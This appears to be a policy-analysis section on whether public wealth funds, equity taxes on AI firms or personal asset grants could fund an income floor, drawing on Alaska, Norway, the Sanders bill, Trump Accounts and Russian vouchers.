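### Who gets paid and who votes

The returns can go to everyone, to some people or to public services. *Our Common Wealth*, by the British think tank IPPR, proposes a fund that would pay a dividend to all young people in the United Kingdom. Limiting the dividend to young people makes each payment larger, which may help someone starting out, but it doesn't provide an income floor for a 50-year-old who loses her job.

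Shares usually carry votes, so someone has to decide how the fund votes. Its managers can vote for whatever raises the return, or a public body can use the votes to change how companies behave, though this may reduce the dividend. A fund could also hold non-voting shares, or stakes too small to control a company.

### Alaska

Oil made Alaska's government suddenly rich in the 1970s. In 1976, voters amended the state constitution to put at least 25% of mineral royalties and similar income into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state may use the principal (the money it has deposited) only for income-producing investments. The amendment does not protect the earnings in this way, and they accumulate in a separate reserve that the legislature can spend by an ordinary majority.

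Alaska's dividend is set by an ordinary law. The first version would have paid people more for each year they had lived in Alaska since it became a state in 1959, but the US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982. Alaska then paid every eligible resident the same $1,000, including children. People have to apply each year and must have lived in the state for the whole previous calendar year. An American floor that built up over several years of residence might face a challenge similar to the one in 1982.

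State law sets out a formula for the dividend:

1. Add up the fund's net income over the last five financial years.
2. Take 21% of the total, which is slightly more than one average year's income.
3. Set aside half of that for dividends.
4. Subtract certain costs and divide the rest by the number of eligible applicants.

If the fund earned $4 billion a year for five years, the formula would set aside $2.1 billion. Shared among 630,000 people, that would be about $3,300 each before costs.

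The state followed this formula for more than three decades. Oil prices collapsed in 2014, and Alaska had no personal income tax or statewide sales tax to make up the lost revenue. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, so residents received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued, arguing that the law required the full payment.

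The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in August 2017 that the legislature must approve the money for dividends every year and that the governor can veto it. The state constitution generally prevents legislators from reserving revenue for a particular purpose in advance. The court held that the 1976 amendment made an exception for deposits into the fund but not for dividends from its earnings.

In 2018, the legislature limited its yearly withdrawal from the fund to 5.25% of the fund's average market value over five of the previous six years. The limit fell to 5% in 2021. The legislature kept the old dividend formula in law but did not settle how to divide the withdrawal between dividends and public services, so politicians bargain over the split every year. Governor Mike Dunleavy won election in 2018 after promising much larger dividends.

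Alaska's dividend now varies widely from year to year. The US Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a 2026 bill that cites Alaska as a precedent, lists dividends of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The 2022 figure includes a one-off payment for energy costs. The bill's summary, which has the same title, values the fund at more than $89 billion. Five per cent of that is about $4.5 billion, or about $6,000 for each of Alaska's roughly 740,000 residents. The 2025 dividend was only $1,000, so most of the money goes to services.

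Alaska's fund has backed a dividend for over 40 years, which is good evidence that a government can save a windfall and share the proceeds. The record is much less reassuring for someone who would depend on the payment. A $1,000 dividend would buy 5% of the floor basket in year 0 of the example economy. The state also cut the dividend when it was short of money, which is when residents were likely to need the payment most. Because the state can spend only the earnings reserve, several bad years in the markets could leave it unable to pay a dividend even with tens of billions of dollars in the principal.

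### Norway

Norway set up its oil fund in 1990 and made the first deposit in 1996. The state puts its net income from oil and gas into the fund, which invests only abroad. This spreads the risk and keeps the oil money from driving up prices and wages at home. The British magazine Prospect puts the fund at well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen.

Since 2001, Norwegian governments have followed a rule that spending from the country's oil fund should, over time, match the fund's expected real return. They first estimated that return at 4% and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. The rule is a political commitment, not a constitutional limit, and it lets governments spend more in a recession and less in a boom. The withdrawals fill the gap between public spending and the state's income from everything except oil and gas.

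Three per cent of $390,000 is about $11,700 a year, more than eleven times Alaska's 2025 dividend. Norwegians receive it as hospitals, schools, pensions and lower taxes. This is better than cash for some needs. A person with cancer may need care that costs ten times her share, and she gets it without anyone having to work out how much extra cash she needs. But a school place can't be used to pay rent, and someone in Norway with no income still relies on conditional benefits. The fund therefore supports a welfare state without giving anyone an entitlement of their own.

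Norway has protected its fund without a constitutional clause like Alaska's. Part of the reason may be that Norway taxes its residents heavily, so it doesn't have to choose between paying dividends and funding schools. An automated economy with little revenue apart from its fund would be more like Alaska.

### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund and the 5% stake

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed a national Public Wealth Fund in April 2026 in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, which describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". According to the passage quoted by Futurism, the fund would hold diversified, long-term assets, including AI companies and the wider set of firms that adopt AI, and could distribute the returns directly to citizens. Policymakers and AI companies would have to work out how to supply the first assets.

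A possible first contribution to a US public wealth fund emerged in July, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI reportedly proposes handing US government 5 percent stake* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes a donation of 1% to 5%, after more than a year of talks with White House officials. According to Prospect, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that Anthropic, Meta and Google do the same.

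The reports describe talks, not a binding agreement. The government would also need a way to hold the shares. President Trump ordered officials in February 2025 to plan a national wealth fund, but no formal fund exists and an executive order can't create one, according to Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, cited by Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Trump supports some kind of public stake, but Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no clear legal mechanism for it. Vice President JD Vance has said that Trump prefers "pre-distribution" to giving away cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. That could mean putting shares in personal accounts instead of a common fund.

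South Korea has also floated an AI dividend. Its largest AI earners, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, make memory chips, a business with highly volatile profits. Both companies' chip businesses lost billions of dollars in 2023 before the AI boom made them very profitable. If a government paid people from the revenue of each good year, the payments would stop in bad years. A fund that saved the windfall and paid out only its return after inflation could keep paying in those years, though the first cheques would be much smaller.

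### Sanders's 50% tax paid in shares

Senator Bernie Sanders proposes to take the assets instead of waiting for a donation. In his opinion article *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's books, art, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, so the public should own half of these companies. His argument is closer to a claim for unpaid work than to the argument about land, because training a model on a book doesn't stop anyone else from reading it.

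The bill applies to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, computing hardware, large AI models or advanced robotics. A company that also has other businesses would have to separate them. The tax would then work in these steps:

1. The company issues new shares until the Treasury holds 50% of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million.
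2. The Treasury receives half of each class of share, so founders can't keep control through a special class with extra votes.
3. The shares go into a fund, and a seven-member commission votes them and chooses representatives for the companies' boards.
4. Each year, Congress may appropriate up to 5% of the fund's average market value, minus running costs, for direct payments and for services such as health care, education and housing.

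Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but whenever a company later issues shares, including to its own staff, it must give the fund an equal number. If a company worth $200 billion, half owned by the fund, wants to raise $20 billion from new investors, it has to issue twice as many shares as it sells. Provided the new investors get fair value for their money, the old private owners' holdings fall from $100 billion to $90 billion and the fund's rise from $100 billion to $110 billion, so half of the new money in effect goes to the public.

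This keeps the fund's share from shrinking, but it also discourages companies from raising money to grow. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish rent from the normal return to capital. Taking half of the shares that exist today may capture a good deal of rent, but taking half of every future investment also taxes the normal return that persuades people to invest. Founders of new companies would face the whole tax once their companies passed $200 million in sales.

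The commission would sometimes vote for goals other than a larger dividend. The bill directs it to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and protects its board representatives from liability when these goals conflict with the company's financial interests. The president would choose the commission's members from lists that congressional leaders submit, could choose no more than four from one party, and could remove members only for misconduct, neglect or inefficiency. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block many decisions but would need some private support to pass its own.

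Anyone hoping to live on the payments would face three problems. Congress has to appropriate the money each year, the same requirement that left Alaska's dividend open to cuts. The average market value covers only the twelve months of the current financial year, so a crash would reduce the payments much sooner than in Alaska. The companies also may not pay enough in dividends.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares and that Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends, although he acknowledged that many AI firms aren't profitable. The bill's wording is slightly looser, barring any payout that would require a sale. For a $7 trillion fund to receive 5% a year, or $350 billion, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in total dividends, because the private owners of the other half would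 receive the same dividend per share.

BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists the last action on the bill, S. 4825, as referral to the Senate Finance Committee on June 18, the day Sanders introduced it. Unless Congress passes the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

### What Americans would receive

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's Senate office, estimates the first payment at more than $1,000 a person. The table assumes that each fund pays out 5% of its value a year, divided among 340 million people. On that basis, the $7 trillion fund would pay about $1,030 a person, consistent with the office's estimate, while a fund holding a 5% stake in one company would pay little.

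| Assets in the fund | Value | Value per American | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, at $852 billion for the company | $43 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 5% of Anthropic, at about $2.2 trillion for the company | $110 billion | $320 | $16 |
| Half of the large AI companies, on Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,030 |

The OpenAI figure comes from its valuation in the first half of 2026. Anthropic now has a market price, which makes it a better guide to current values. The Associated Press (2026), in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, reported that the company was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November. Its shares have since risen, implying a value of about $2.2 trillion in early December. Even if OpenAI were worth that much, its 5% gift would pay each person only about $16 a year.

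Sanders's estimate uses valuations from June. Each 10% change in the companies' combined value changes the yearly payment by about $103. A half stake in Anthropic alone would now pay about $160 a person.

These sums are small next to the wages they might have to replace. Prospect puts US workers' earnings in 2024 at almost $12 trillion, and the $350 billion from Sanders's fund would replace about 3% of that. Paying every adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.1 trillion a year. A fund would need $62 trillion of assets to cover that if it paid out 5% a year, or $78 trillion if it paid out 4%.

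### A tenth of all capital in the example economy

A public fund with a larger stake in a more automated economy could pay for a floor. The example fund pays $3,500 in year 0, which covers 18% of the basket, and $85,000 in year 20, which covers 104%. If prices and capital income change at steady rates, the payment covers about three-quarters of the basket in year 10 and first covers all of it after about seventeen and a half years, compared with ten and a half for the full land dividend.

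These figures assume that the fund still owns a tenth of all capital in year 20. A fund that pays out everything it earns cannot buy new machines, while private owners keep investing. If half of the capital in year 20 belonged to new ventures in which the fund had no stake, its share would be 5%, and the payment of $42,500 would buy about half the basket. To keep its tenth, the fund would have to reinvest some of its income or receive new shares, as in Sanders's bill. The real return rule preserves the fund's purchasing power, but not its share of a fast-growing economy.

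Together, the fund and the land dividend could pay $185,000 in year 20, more than twice the cost of the basket, so people could still afford the basket if either payment fell by half. In year 0 the two would pay only $8,500, so people would still need other money early in the transition.

### How capable would AI have to be?

In *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, Nayebi (2025) estimates when income from AI could pay for a basic income without new taxes or new jobs. The basic income would be $12,000 a year for each American adult, about 11% of national output. Nayebi concludes that AI would have to be five to six times as productive as earlier automation, which could happen between 2028 and 2052, depending on how fast AI improves.

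In the model, machines do 42% of all tasks and people do the rest. Both kinds of task are essential, and no new ones appear. The government receives a share T of the income from AI capital, through ownership or tax, and loses a fraction c of it to running costs. If R is capital's share of national output and B is the cost of the basic income as a share of output, the scheme is affordable when

T × (1 − c) × R ≥ B.

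To connect this with technology, the paper assumes that

R = (γa)^(1/σ) × (Aκ)^((σ − 1)/σ).

γ is AI's capability compared with earlier automation, and a is the fraction of tasks that machines do. A is general productivity, κ is the capital stock divided by yearly output, and σ measures how easily one task can replace another. Nayebi sets σ at 0.66. The saving rate is 22%, capital wears out at 5.6% a year, and productivity grows by 1.1% a year. T is 14.5%, based on the effective US corporate tax rate, and c is between 50% and 60% in the main results.

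The headline result fails under the model's own assumptions. Even if capital earned all of the country's income, a government that received 14.5% and lost half of it would have 7.25% of output to spend, which is less than the 11% it needs. Capital would have to earn 152% of output to meet the target. The formula still gives a threshold because it doesn't cap R at 100%.

Another problem is that raising AI capability, γ, in the paper's production formula lowers output, because the model treats tasks as hard to substitute. With Nayebi's parameters and one unit each of capital and labour, doubling capability cuts output by about 65%. We therefore can't use the dates from 2028 to 2052 to tell when a country could afford a basic income.

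The condition for affordability is still useful without the capability formula. Whether the dividend is affordable depends more on the size of the public share than on exactly how capable the machines are. If the public share were a third and half of it went to running costs, capital would have to earn two-thirds of national output. In the example economy, capital earns too little in year 0 (35%) but enough by year 20 (85%). The deduction for running costs may be too large, since national accounts already subtract wages and supplies before counting capital income. With no deduction, a public share of 14.5% would be enough once capital earned 76% of output.

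Nayebi also finds that a monopoly would make a basic income easier to fund, because it earns larger profits. But those profits come from higher prices, which people living on the basic income would also have to pay. A government would usually do better to let competition make basic goods cheaper.

### A state that profits from the firms it regulates

A government that owns shares in AI companies has a reason to protect their profits. DeHaven argues that it can't stay neutral, because it also buys from the companies, taxes them and investigates them. Nathan Sanders, who is not the senator, and the security researcher Bruce Schneier share this concern. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026), they expect public ownership to encourage lighter regulation and weaker competition. They suspect that AI billionaires are open to the idea because they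 expect to gain more from favourable policies than they give up in shares. Sanders and Schneier prefer to tax data centres' energy use and to build publicly run AI models that compete with private ones.

Governments already have this conflict of interest to some extent. *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026) cites a Cato estimate that the US government holds stakes of some kind in 20 companies. Any government that taxes profits also gains when companies earn more. But share prices reflect expected profits for years ahead, so a strict new rule can reduce the fund's value on the day it is announced. Politicians will notice that loss if every voter receives a cheque from the fund.

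Norway offers some evidence of this pressure. Sanders and Schneier argue that the country's dependence on oil companies has held back climate action, and Prospect notes that Norway still issues licences for Arctic drilling. Norway had an oil industry to protect before it had a fund, so the fund may not be the cause. A more direct example came in November 2025, when parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions during a review. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell some of the world's largest technology companies.

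The strength of this objection depends on what the fund holds. If a safety law reduced the value of AI companies by 10%, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and each American's payment would fall by about $103. A fund that held the S&P 500 index of large US companies would lose about 3%, since Prospect puts the seven largest technology companies at roughly a third of the index. A worldwide fund that included land and bonds would lose less. Broad ownership weakens the incentive to regulate AI companies lightly, but it also gives up the control over them that Sanders wants.

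### Concentrated risk

A fund invested only in AI companies would pay most if AI succeeded, which is also when people would most need the money. That is a good reason for a fund that supports a floor to hold AI shares. But people could lose their jobs to AI without these companies making money, because competition might pass the gains to customers or a foreign rival might take the market.

Share prices can also change quickly for reasons that have nothing to do with wages. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week of the November listing and stood about 45% above it by early December. A 5% stake would pay each American about $11 a year at the lower price and $16 at the higher one. That difference hardly matters, but a proportional change in a $20,000 floor would be about $9,000.

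Sanders's Senate office says the companies, not the federal government, would bear the loss if their value fell. The government would not lose any purchase money, because it would pay nothing for the shares, but people who had come to depend on the dividend would also bear the loss.

### People in other countries

Sanders justifies his bill by arguing that AI was built on the knowledge of all humanity, but the fund would pay only people in the United States. If everyone whose culture and knowledge went into AI had an equal claim, the $350 billion would pay about 8.2 billion people around $43 each a year. That would be negligible in the United States but noticeable to someone living on $2 a day.

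Other countries can buy shares in AI companies on the open market, as Norway does, and several rich ones could build up large holdings. Poor countries can't do this from their own savings. To pay each person $1 a day at a 4% annual payout, a fund needs about $9,100 in assets per person, many times the average yearly income in the poorest countries.

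## Giving each person assets of their own

A government could put shares in people's own names instead of keeping them in a public fund. In the example economy, a tenth of all capital pays each person $3,500 in year 0 and $85,000 in year 20 under either arrangement. Personal ownership would make it harder for politicians to spend the money on something else, as Alaska's politicians have done with much of the oil fund's earnings. But people can usually sell assets they own, and anyone who sells their shares loses the baseline income those shares provided.

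### What each person would hold

In 2017 the Institute for the Future, a Californian research group, proposed the broadest version of the idea. Its *Universal Basic Assets* covers private assets such as money, land and housing, public assets such as schools and utilities, and open assets such as Wikipedia and AI tools. People could sell or borrow against a house, but they could only use a school or Wikipedia. The institute says it isn't calling for anyone to seize and redistribute property. The framework is mostly a checklist of what people need, and it doesn't specify how much each person should get or who should pay.

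The Yale law professors Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott made a more specific proposal in *The Stakeholder Society* (1999). Each young American would receive $80,000, normally in four yearly payments from the age of 21, and could spend it on college, a business or anything else. People who hadn't finished high school would receive only the investment income from their grant. A 2% yearly tax on wealth would pay for the grants at first, and recipients who could afford it would repay theirs at death. Ackerman and Alstott accepted that some people would waste the money. An $80,000 grant invested at 4% above inflation would pay $3,200 a year, or 16% of the basket in year 0, so it works better as a start in adult life than as a floor.

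Growiec and colleagues describe a 2025 plan for universal basic capital (UBC) by M. B. Garman, an emeritus professor at Berkeley. Large companies would transfer part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Each company's contribution would depend on its domestic sales, so it could not escape the charge by moving abroad. In 1994, the economist John Roemer proposed giving every adult coupons that could buy shares in mutual funds but could not be exchanged for cash.

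Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested giving people computing power. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* quotes him wondering in 2024 whether everybody might get "a slice of GPT-7's compute", meaning time on the machines that run a future AI model. They could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* quotes him adding that people would own "part of the productivity". He gave no further detail, as TechSpot noted, so it isn't clear whether a slice would be a fixed amount of computing or a fixed share of the total.

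### Trump Accounts

In 2025, the US Congress created Trump Accounts, a small scheme that gives children investments of their own. The first deposits arrived in July 2026. The government puts in $1,000 for each US citizen born from 2025 to 2028. The IRS (2025) says that family, friends and employers can together contribute up to $5,000 a year, and that charities and governments can give more. The money goes into funds that track an index of mainly American shares. It generally can't be withdrawn before the year the child turns 18. After that, the account follows ordinary retirement account rules, which usually include a penalty for withdrawals before the age of 59½, with exceptions for uses such as college.

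Take-up of the $1,000 has been low. *Treasury Completes Automatic Enrollment for Trump Accounts* (2026) reports that the Treasury finished opening accounts automatically for more than 60 million children in October 2026, but a parent must still claim the account through an app before the child can receive the government's money. Political Wire's *Millions Aren't Claiming Their Kids' Trump Accounts* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal estimate that about 1.7 million children, roughly a quarter of those eligible, had received the money after five months. In a September survey reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026), only 55% of eligible parents had heard of the accounts. Claims have since sped up, with nearly a million in the five days before December 1. But a baseline entitlement that depends on someone finding an app and proving their identity will miss many people, probably including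 some who need it most.

About 27 million of the nearly 70 million Trump Accounts hold money, just over $9 billion in total. The government's $1,000 deposits make up only about $1.7 billion of this. Family and friends have put in more than $1 billion (Ramesh, 2026, *Trump Accounts draw more than $1 billion in family contributions*). Most of the rest seems to come from Michael and Susan Dell, who pledged $250 to each of 25 million children, so most of the scheme's money so far is charity, not something people are entitled to.

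The accounts are also far too small to live on. At 4% above inflation, $1,000 grows to about $2,030 in 18 years and could then pay about $81 a year. Paying for the year 0 basket would take an account of $500,000, or a deposit of about $247,000 at birth. A family that adds $5,000 every year would give its child about $130,000 by 18, so the scheme could widen the gap between rich and poor children.

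### How much control people get

A personal account might still be better than cash of the same value if it gave people more power. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main schemes by how much control citizens have over the assets that produce their income.

| Scheme, from least control to most | What citizens control |
|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing, because they depend on owners' willingness to give |
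| Universal basic income | Their votes for politicians, who can tax and regulate companies |
| Public wealth fund | The same votes, for a state that is also a shareholder and receives dividends wherever a company moves |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares, with votes and dividends that don't pass through the state |
| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Their own shares and a device that can shut down particular machines |

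The argument for more control is that a government might stop paying people once machines do all the work. Democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because employers needed educated workers, who could organise and strike. People would lose that threat if their work were no longer needed. A kill switch, meaning a device for disabling critical infrastructure, would restore something like it. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that such devices could be extremely dangerous, and they include the idea mainly to show what direct control would mean.

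They also think this fear may be too pessimistic. Every rich country supports large numbers of elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value. This support continues because taxpayers enforce the rules on one another, and they could keep doing so after automation.

Trammell and Ho offer several reasons for giving people shares directly instead of cash to buy them. People used to living on wages might save too little. Concentrated ownership could let a few people dominate politics, which harms everyone, including those who chose to invest. A large investor can also buy into private companies more cheaply than millions of small ones can. Still, even people who want wider ownership might prefer to give cash, which lets recipients decide for themselves what they need.

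The argument about cost favours a public fund over personal accounts, because a fund is the larger investor. The argument about political power is more serious, but small shareholders have very little control. SpaceX has promised one new share to every active Trump Account. Lin (2026), in *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*, calculates that 70 million new shares would dilute the other owners' holdings by about 0.5% but their voting power by only 0.1%, because each share in the company's other class carries ten votes. Elon Musk would still control about 82% of the votes. Personal shares would give people real influence only if they carried equal votes and someone organised the holders to vote together.

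### How personal capital compares with taxes

Growiec and colleagues compare policies by how much they reduce inequality in the long run. They rank UBC first because it spreads both the ownership of capital and the income from it. If the government pays out the proceeds equally, taxes on capital or computing hardware and sales of permits to build robots and computers spread the income but not the ownership. Taxes on land, energy or consumption have weaker or less certain effects. A tax on AI software, such as a charge for each token (a small piece of text that a model processes), has no lasting effect on inequality.

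UBC ranks above a capital tax partly because it doesn't need to be indexed. If you own a fraction of all capital, your income rises when capital income rises. A cash payment can also rise with capital income if the law ties the two together, but capital owners would then have a reason to lobby for a weaker link, and to hide their capital or move it abroad.

Like a public fund, UBC keeps pace only if its fraction of the capital stays the same. Suppose that capital earns a return r and the total stock grows at a rate g, with new companies raising the money from investors. To keep her fraction, a holder with assets worth W must reinvest g × W each year, which leaves her

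(r − g) × W

to spend. With $100,000 of assets, a return of 8% and growth of 6%, she can spend only $2,000 of her $8,000. If she spends it all, her fraction of the capital falls by more than two-thirds over 20 years. Companies that pay for their growth out of their own profits don't dilute her in this way. For the rest, the scheme would need to keep adding new shares.

Revenue from the software tax shrinks relative to output because, in the model, AI software becomes abundant while hardware remains scarce. If software earns 20% of national income, a 20% tax on it raises 4% of output. If software's share later falls to 2%, the same tax raises 0.4%. This decline matters less for a floor than for equality, because if output has grown tenfold in the meantime, the tax still raises as many dollars. If software keeps a fixed share of income, as the model's growth assumptions may imply, the tax keeps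 raising the same share of output.

The ranking leaves out much that someone designing a floor would need to know. Besides omitting land, the model doesn't predict how large any payment would be or how UBC would change people's saving. It assumes that people keep control of AI, and it measures inequality, not whether the poorest person can buy the basket. Growiec and colleagues add that holdings must not be transferable, because otherwise UBC would stop reducing inequality, but they don't model what happens when people sell. Russia has tried transferable holdings, and Alaska has tried non-transferable ones.

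### Russia's vouchers

In October 1992, the Russian government began offering a privatisation voucher to every citizen, including children, for a small fee. About 148 million people were eligible, and nearly all collected one. Each voucher had a face value of 10,000 roubles. Its owner could exchange it for shares at an auction, put it into an investment fund or sell it to anyone for cash. Anatoly Chubais, who ran the programme, said that a voucher would eventually be worth two Volga cars.

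For most of the programme, a voucher sold for between $5 and $20. Consumer prices had risen about 26-fold in 1992, and many families needed food more than shares. Even at $20 each, all the vouchers together were worth only about $3 billion. Prices in the voucher auction for Gazprom, the state gas company, implied a value of around $250 million for the whole company. By 1997, the stock market valued it at about $40 billion.

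Holders who sold their vouchers did get cash during a crisis, and workers could use theirs to buy shares in their own workplaces on favourable terms. By the time the programme ended in mid-1994, tens of millions of people owned shares directly or through funds. Keeping the shares was risky too, since the Russian market lost about 90% of its value in the crash of 1997 and 1998. Many people who had put their vouchers into investment funds lost everything when the funds collapsed or disappeared.

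Ownership soon became concentrated. Brokers bought vouchers in bulk, often on the street, and managers bought shares from their workers, sometimes after pressuring them. But free sale was only one cause. The programme favoured managers and workers from the start, and weak courts let managers issue new shares that diluted everyone else's. Some of the largest fortunes came later, in 1995 and 1996, when the government let a few bankers acquire stakes in oil and metal companies cheaply in return for loans. A ban on selling vouchers would have prevented the street sales but not these deals.

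### Alaska Native corporations

In 1971, the US Congress settled the land claims of Alaska Natives by transferring about 44 million acres and $962.5 million to new corporations they would own. About 80,000 people enrolled, so the settlement came to roughly 550 acres and $12,000 each. A member typically received 100 shares in a regional corporation, and many also received shares in a village corporation.

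The law barred people from selling their shares for 20 years. Shortly before the ban was due to end, Congress extended it indefinitely but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. No regional corporation has lifted it. Shares can pass to heirs, to close relatives as gifts, or to a former spouse in a divorce.

The ban kept the corporations, and most of the land, under Native ownership. Shareholders have received dividends, scholarships and preference for jobs. Some payments were very large. Cook Inlet Region, which had invested in mobile phone companies, paid about $50,000 to a typical holder of 100 shares around 2000. Without the ban, someone who had sold their shares in a bad year would have missed that payment. The regional corporations must also share 70% of their timber and mineral income with one another, so people in poorer regions get some of the benefit from richer ones.

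But the ban didn't guarantee shareholders an income. The economist Steve Colt estimated that by 1993 the regional corporations had lost about $380 million in their own businesses, or roughly 80% of the cash they started with. One of them, Bering Straits, went through bankruptcy. Several recovered partly because a temporary tax rule let them sell their losses to profitable companies. Because of the ban, shareholders couldn't sell out of a badly run corporation or raise money for a house or an operation by selling their shares, and managers didn't have to fear a takeover.

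The original law also gave nothing to people born after December 18, 1971, unless they inherited shares. Only some corporations, including Arctic Slope and NANA, have since voted to issue shares to younger people. Doing so reduces each older shareholder's part of the dividend. When the number of shares is fixed, ownership becomes unequal over generations even if nobody can sell, because some people inherit from several relatives and others from none.

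The two cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of selling. Russians received claims on companies they knew little about, during an economic collapse, while Alaska Natives received land they had long lived on, in a country whose courts enforced their rights. Still, Russia shows how quickly people can sell a claim for very little when they are poor and nobody knows its value. Both conditions are likely early in an AI transition, and nobody knows the value of tradable claims on resources in space either.

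### The case for letting people sell

A ban on selling treats adults as if they can't judge their own interests. A person with a terminal illness has little use for 40 years of dividends, and someone who wants to start a business may need all her money at once. If both sides are well informed, a sale leaves them both better off. An owner with $10,000 of credit card debt at 20% and $10,000 of shares that earn 5% loses $1,500 a year if she can't sell the shares to pay off the debt.

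Letting people sell their assets freely also makes the assets more productive. Investors can sell their shares in a badly managed company, which puts pressure on its managers, and can spread their money so that one failure doesn't ruin them. Other investors can use the resulting share prices to judge where money is likely to be useful.

In the example economy, people who sold their holdings too cheaply could end up with nothing. A holding that pays $3,500 in year 0 would sell for $70,000 if buyers wanted a 5% return and expected no growth. That would buy the basket for only three and a half years. If everyone knew that the income would rise steadily to $85,000 by year 20 and then stay there, the same holding would sell for about $913,000. Selling at that price needn't make anyone poor, since $913,000 invested at 5% would pay about $45,600 a year.

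A seller's poverty also affects other people, because when she runs out of money, the public must either let her go without or pay for her floor a second time. Buyers and sellers would both know this, so some people might sell early and rely on a rescue. This is a good reason to protect an amount large enough to live on, but not to ban people from selling what they own beyond that.

### Rules between free sale and a ban

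A government could make people wait before selling their assets, as Trump Accounts already do for donated shares. Under the rules described in *Musk's SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts' stock rules to the test* (Almazora, 2026), families can't refuse the shares and generally can't sell them for five years or until the end of the year the child turns 17, whichever comes first. The Treasury says donors hope this will make families feel they have a stake in the company. Adam Michel of the Cato Institute objects that families choose neither the investment nor when to sell it. SpaceX's share price fell by about 13% between mid-October and late November, which illustrates the risk of locking a child into one company. Applying a waiting period to a broad fund would be safer.

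Waiting gives people time to learn what an asset is worth. In the example economy, the holding pays about $17,200 by year 10, so it would sell for about $345,000 even if buyers still expected no growth. But a lender could offer cash today for a promise to hand over the shares later. The law would have to make such promises unenforceable, much as US law stops people from borrowing against their Social Security benefits.

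People could also sell their income in advance but keep the asset itself. This protects them only if the law limits how far ahead they can sell. For an asset with a steady income and a 5% return, the next N years of payments make up

1 − 1/1.05^N

of its value. Five years of income is 22% of the value, while 20 years is 62%. A person who sold 50 years of income would have sold almost everything, even though she still owned the shares on paper. A limit of one or two years would let people deal with an emergency without giving up their floor for long.

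Holders of Roemer's coupons couldn't cash out, but they could switch from a bad fund to a better one, an option Alaska Native shareholders never had. When a holder died, the coupons would return to the state, which could then give new adults their share. This would also keep inheritance from gradually concentrating ownership.

The simplest combination would be to bar people from selling the income they need to buy the basket and let them sell the rest. In year 20, an inalienable land dividend of $100,000 would cover the whole basket, so people could sell their shares without losing their floor. In year 0, land and a tenth of all capital together pay only $8,500, so nothing would be left over to sell.

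### Why computing time can lose its value

If people could sell each year's hours from a grant of computing time but not their right to future hours, the grant would already follow the rule of selling income but not principal. But the hours may become nearly worthless. Suppose everyone receives 10,000 hours a year on a certain type of machine, and each hour sells for $2 in year 0. The grant is worth $20,000 that year, enough to buy the basket. If computing falls in price by 90% over 20 years, like the other goods in the example economy, the grant will be worth $2,000 in year 20, when the basket costs $81,600. If its price halves every two years instead, the grant will be worth about $20.

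If the price of computing fell, the holder could still do as much computing as before, but selling her share would cover less of her rent. Altman's own plans would help lower the price. In Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, he says that the best approach is to "flood the market" with computing, because a shortage would raise the price and leave AI to the rich. A grant of computing time would be most valuable in such a shortage, so it is better insurance against losing access to AI than against losing a wage.

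A fixed share of all computing capacity would hold its value better than a fixed number of computing hours. If the number of hours available grew 100-fold while the price of each fell by 90%, the share would be worth ten times as much. But somebody has to pay for new data centres, so people who received only a share of today's machines would own a shrinking part of the total. A share of one model's computing would be worse still, because it could lose its value as soon as a better model came out.

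## Measuring the floor when prices move apart

A payment that rises every year with official inflation can still stop covering a person's living costs. Official inflation is an average of price changes. In the example economy, land becomes 20 times as expensive while everything else becomes 90% cheaper, so the average depends on how much weight each price gets. The usual weights come from the whole population's spending, which differs from the spending of someone who lives on the payment.

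### Two ways to average prices

A price index combines many price changes into one number, usually by comparing what a fixed list of goods costs at two dates. Let p be the price of a good and q the quantity people buy, with 0 for the earlier date and 1 for the later one. Diewert (2021), in *Basic Index Number Theory*, gives the two standard formulas, which take their names from the nineteenth-century economists Étienne Laspeyres and Hermann Paasche:

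Laspeyres = Σ p₁q₀ / Σ p₀q₀

Paasche = Σ p₁q₁ / Σ p₀q₁.

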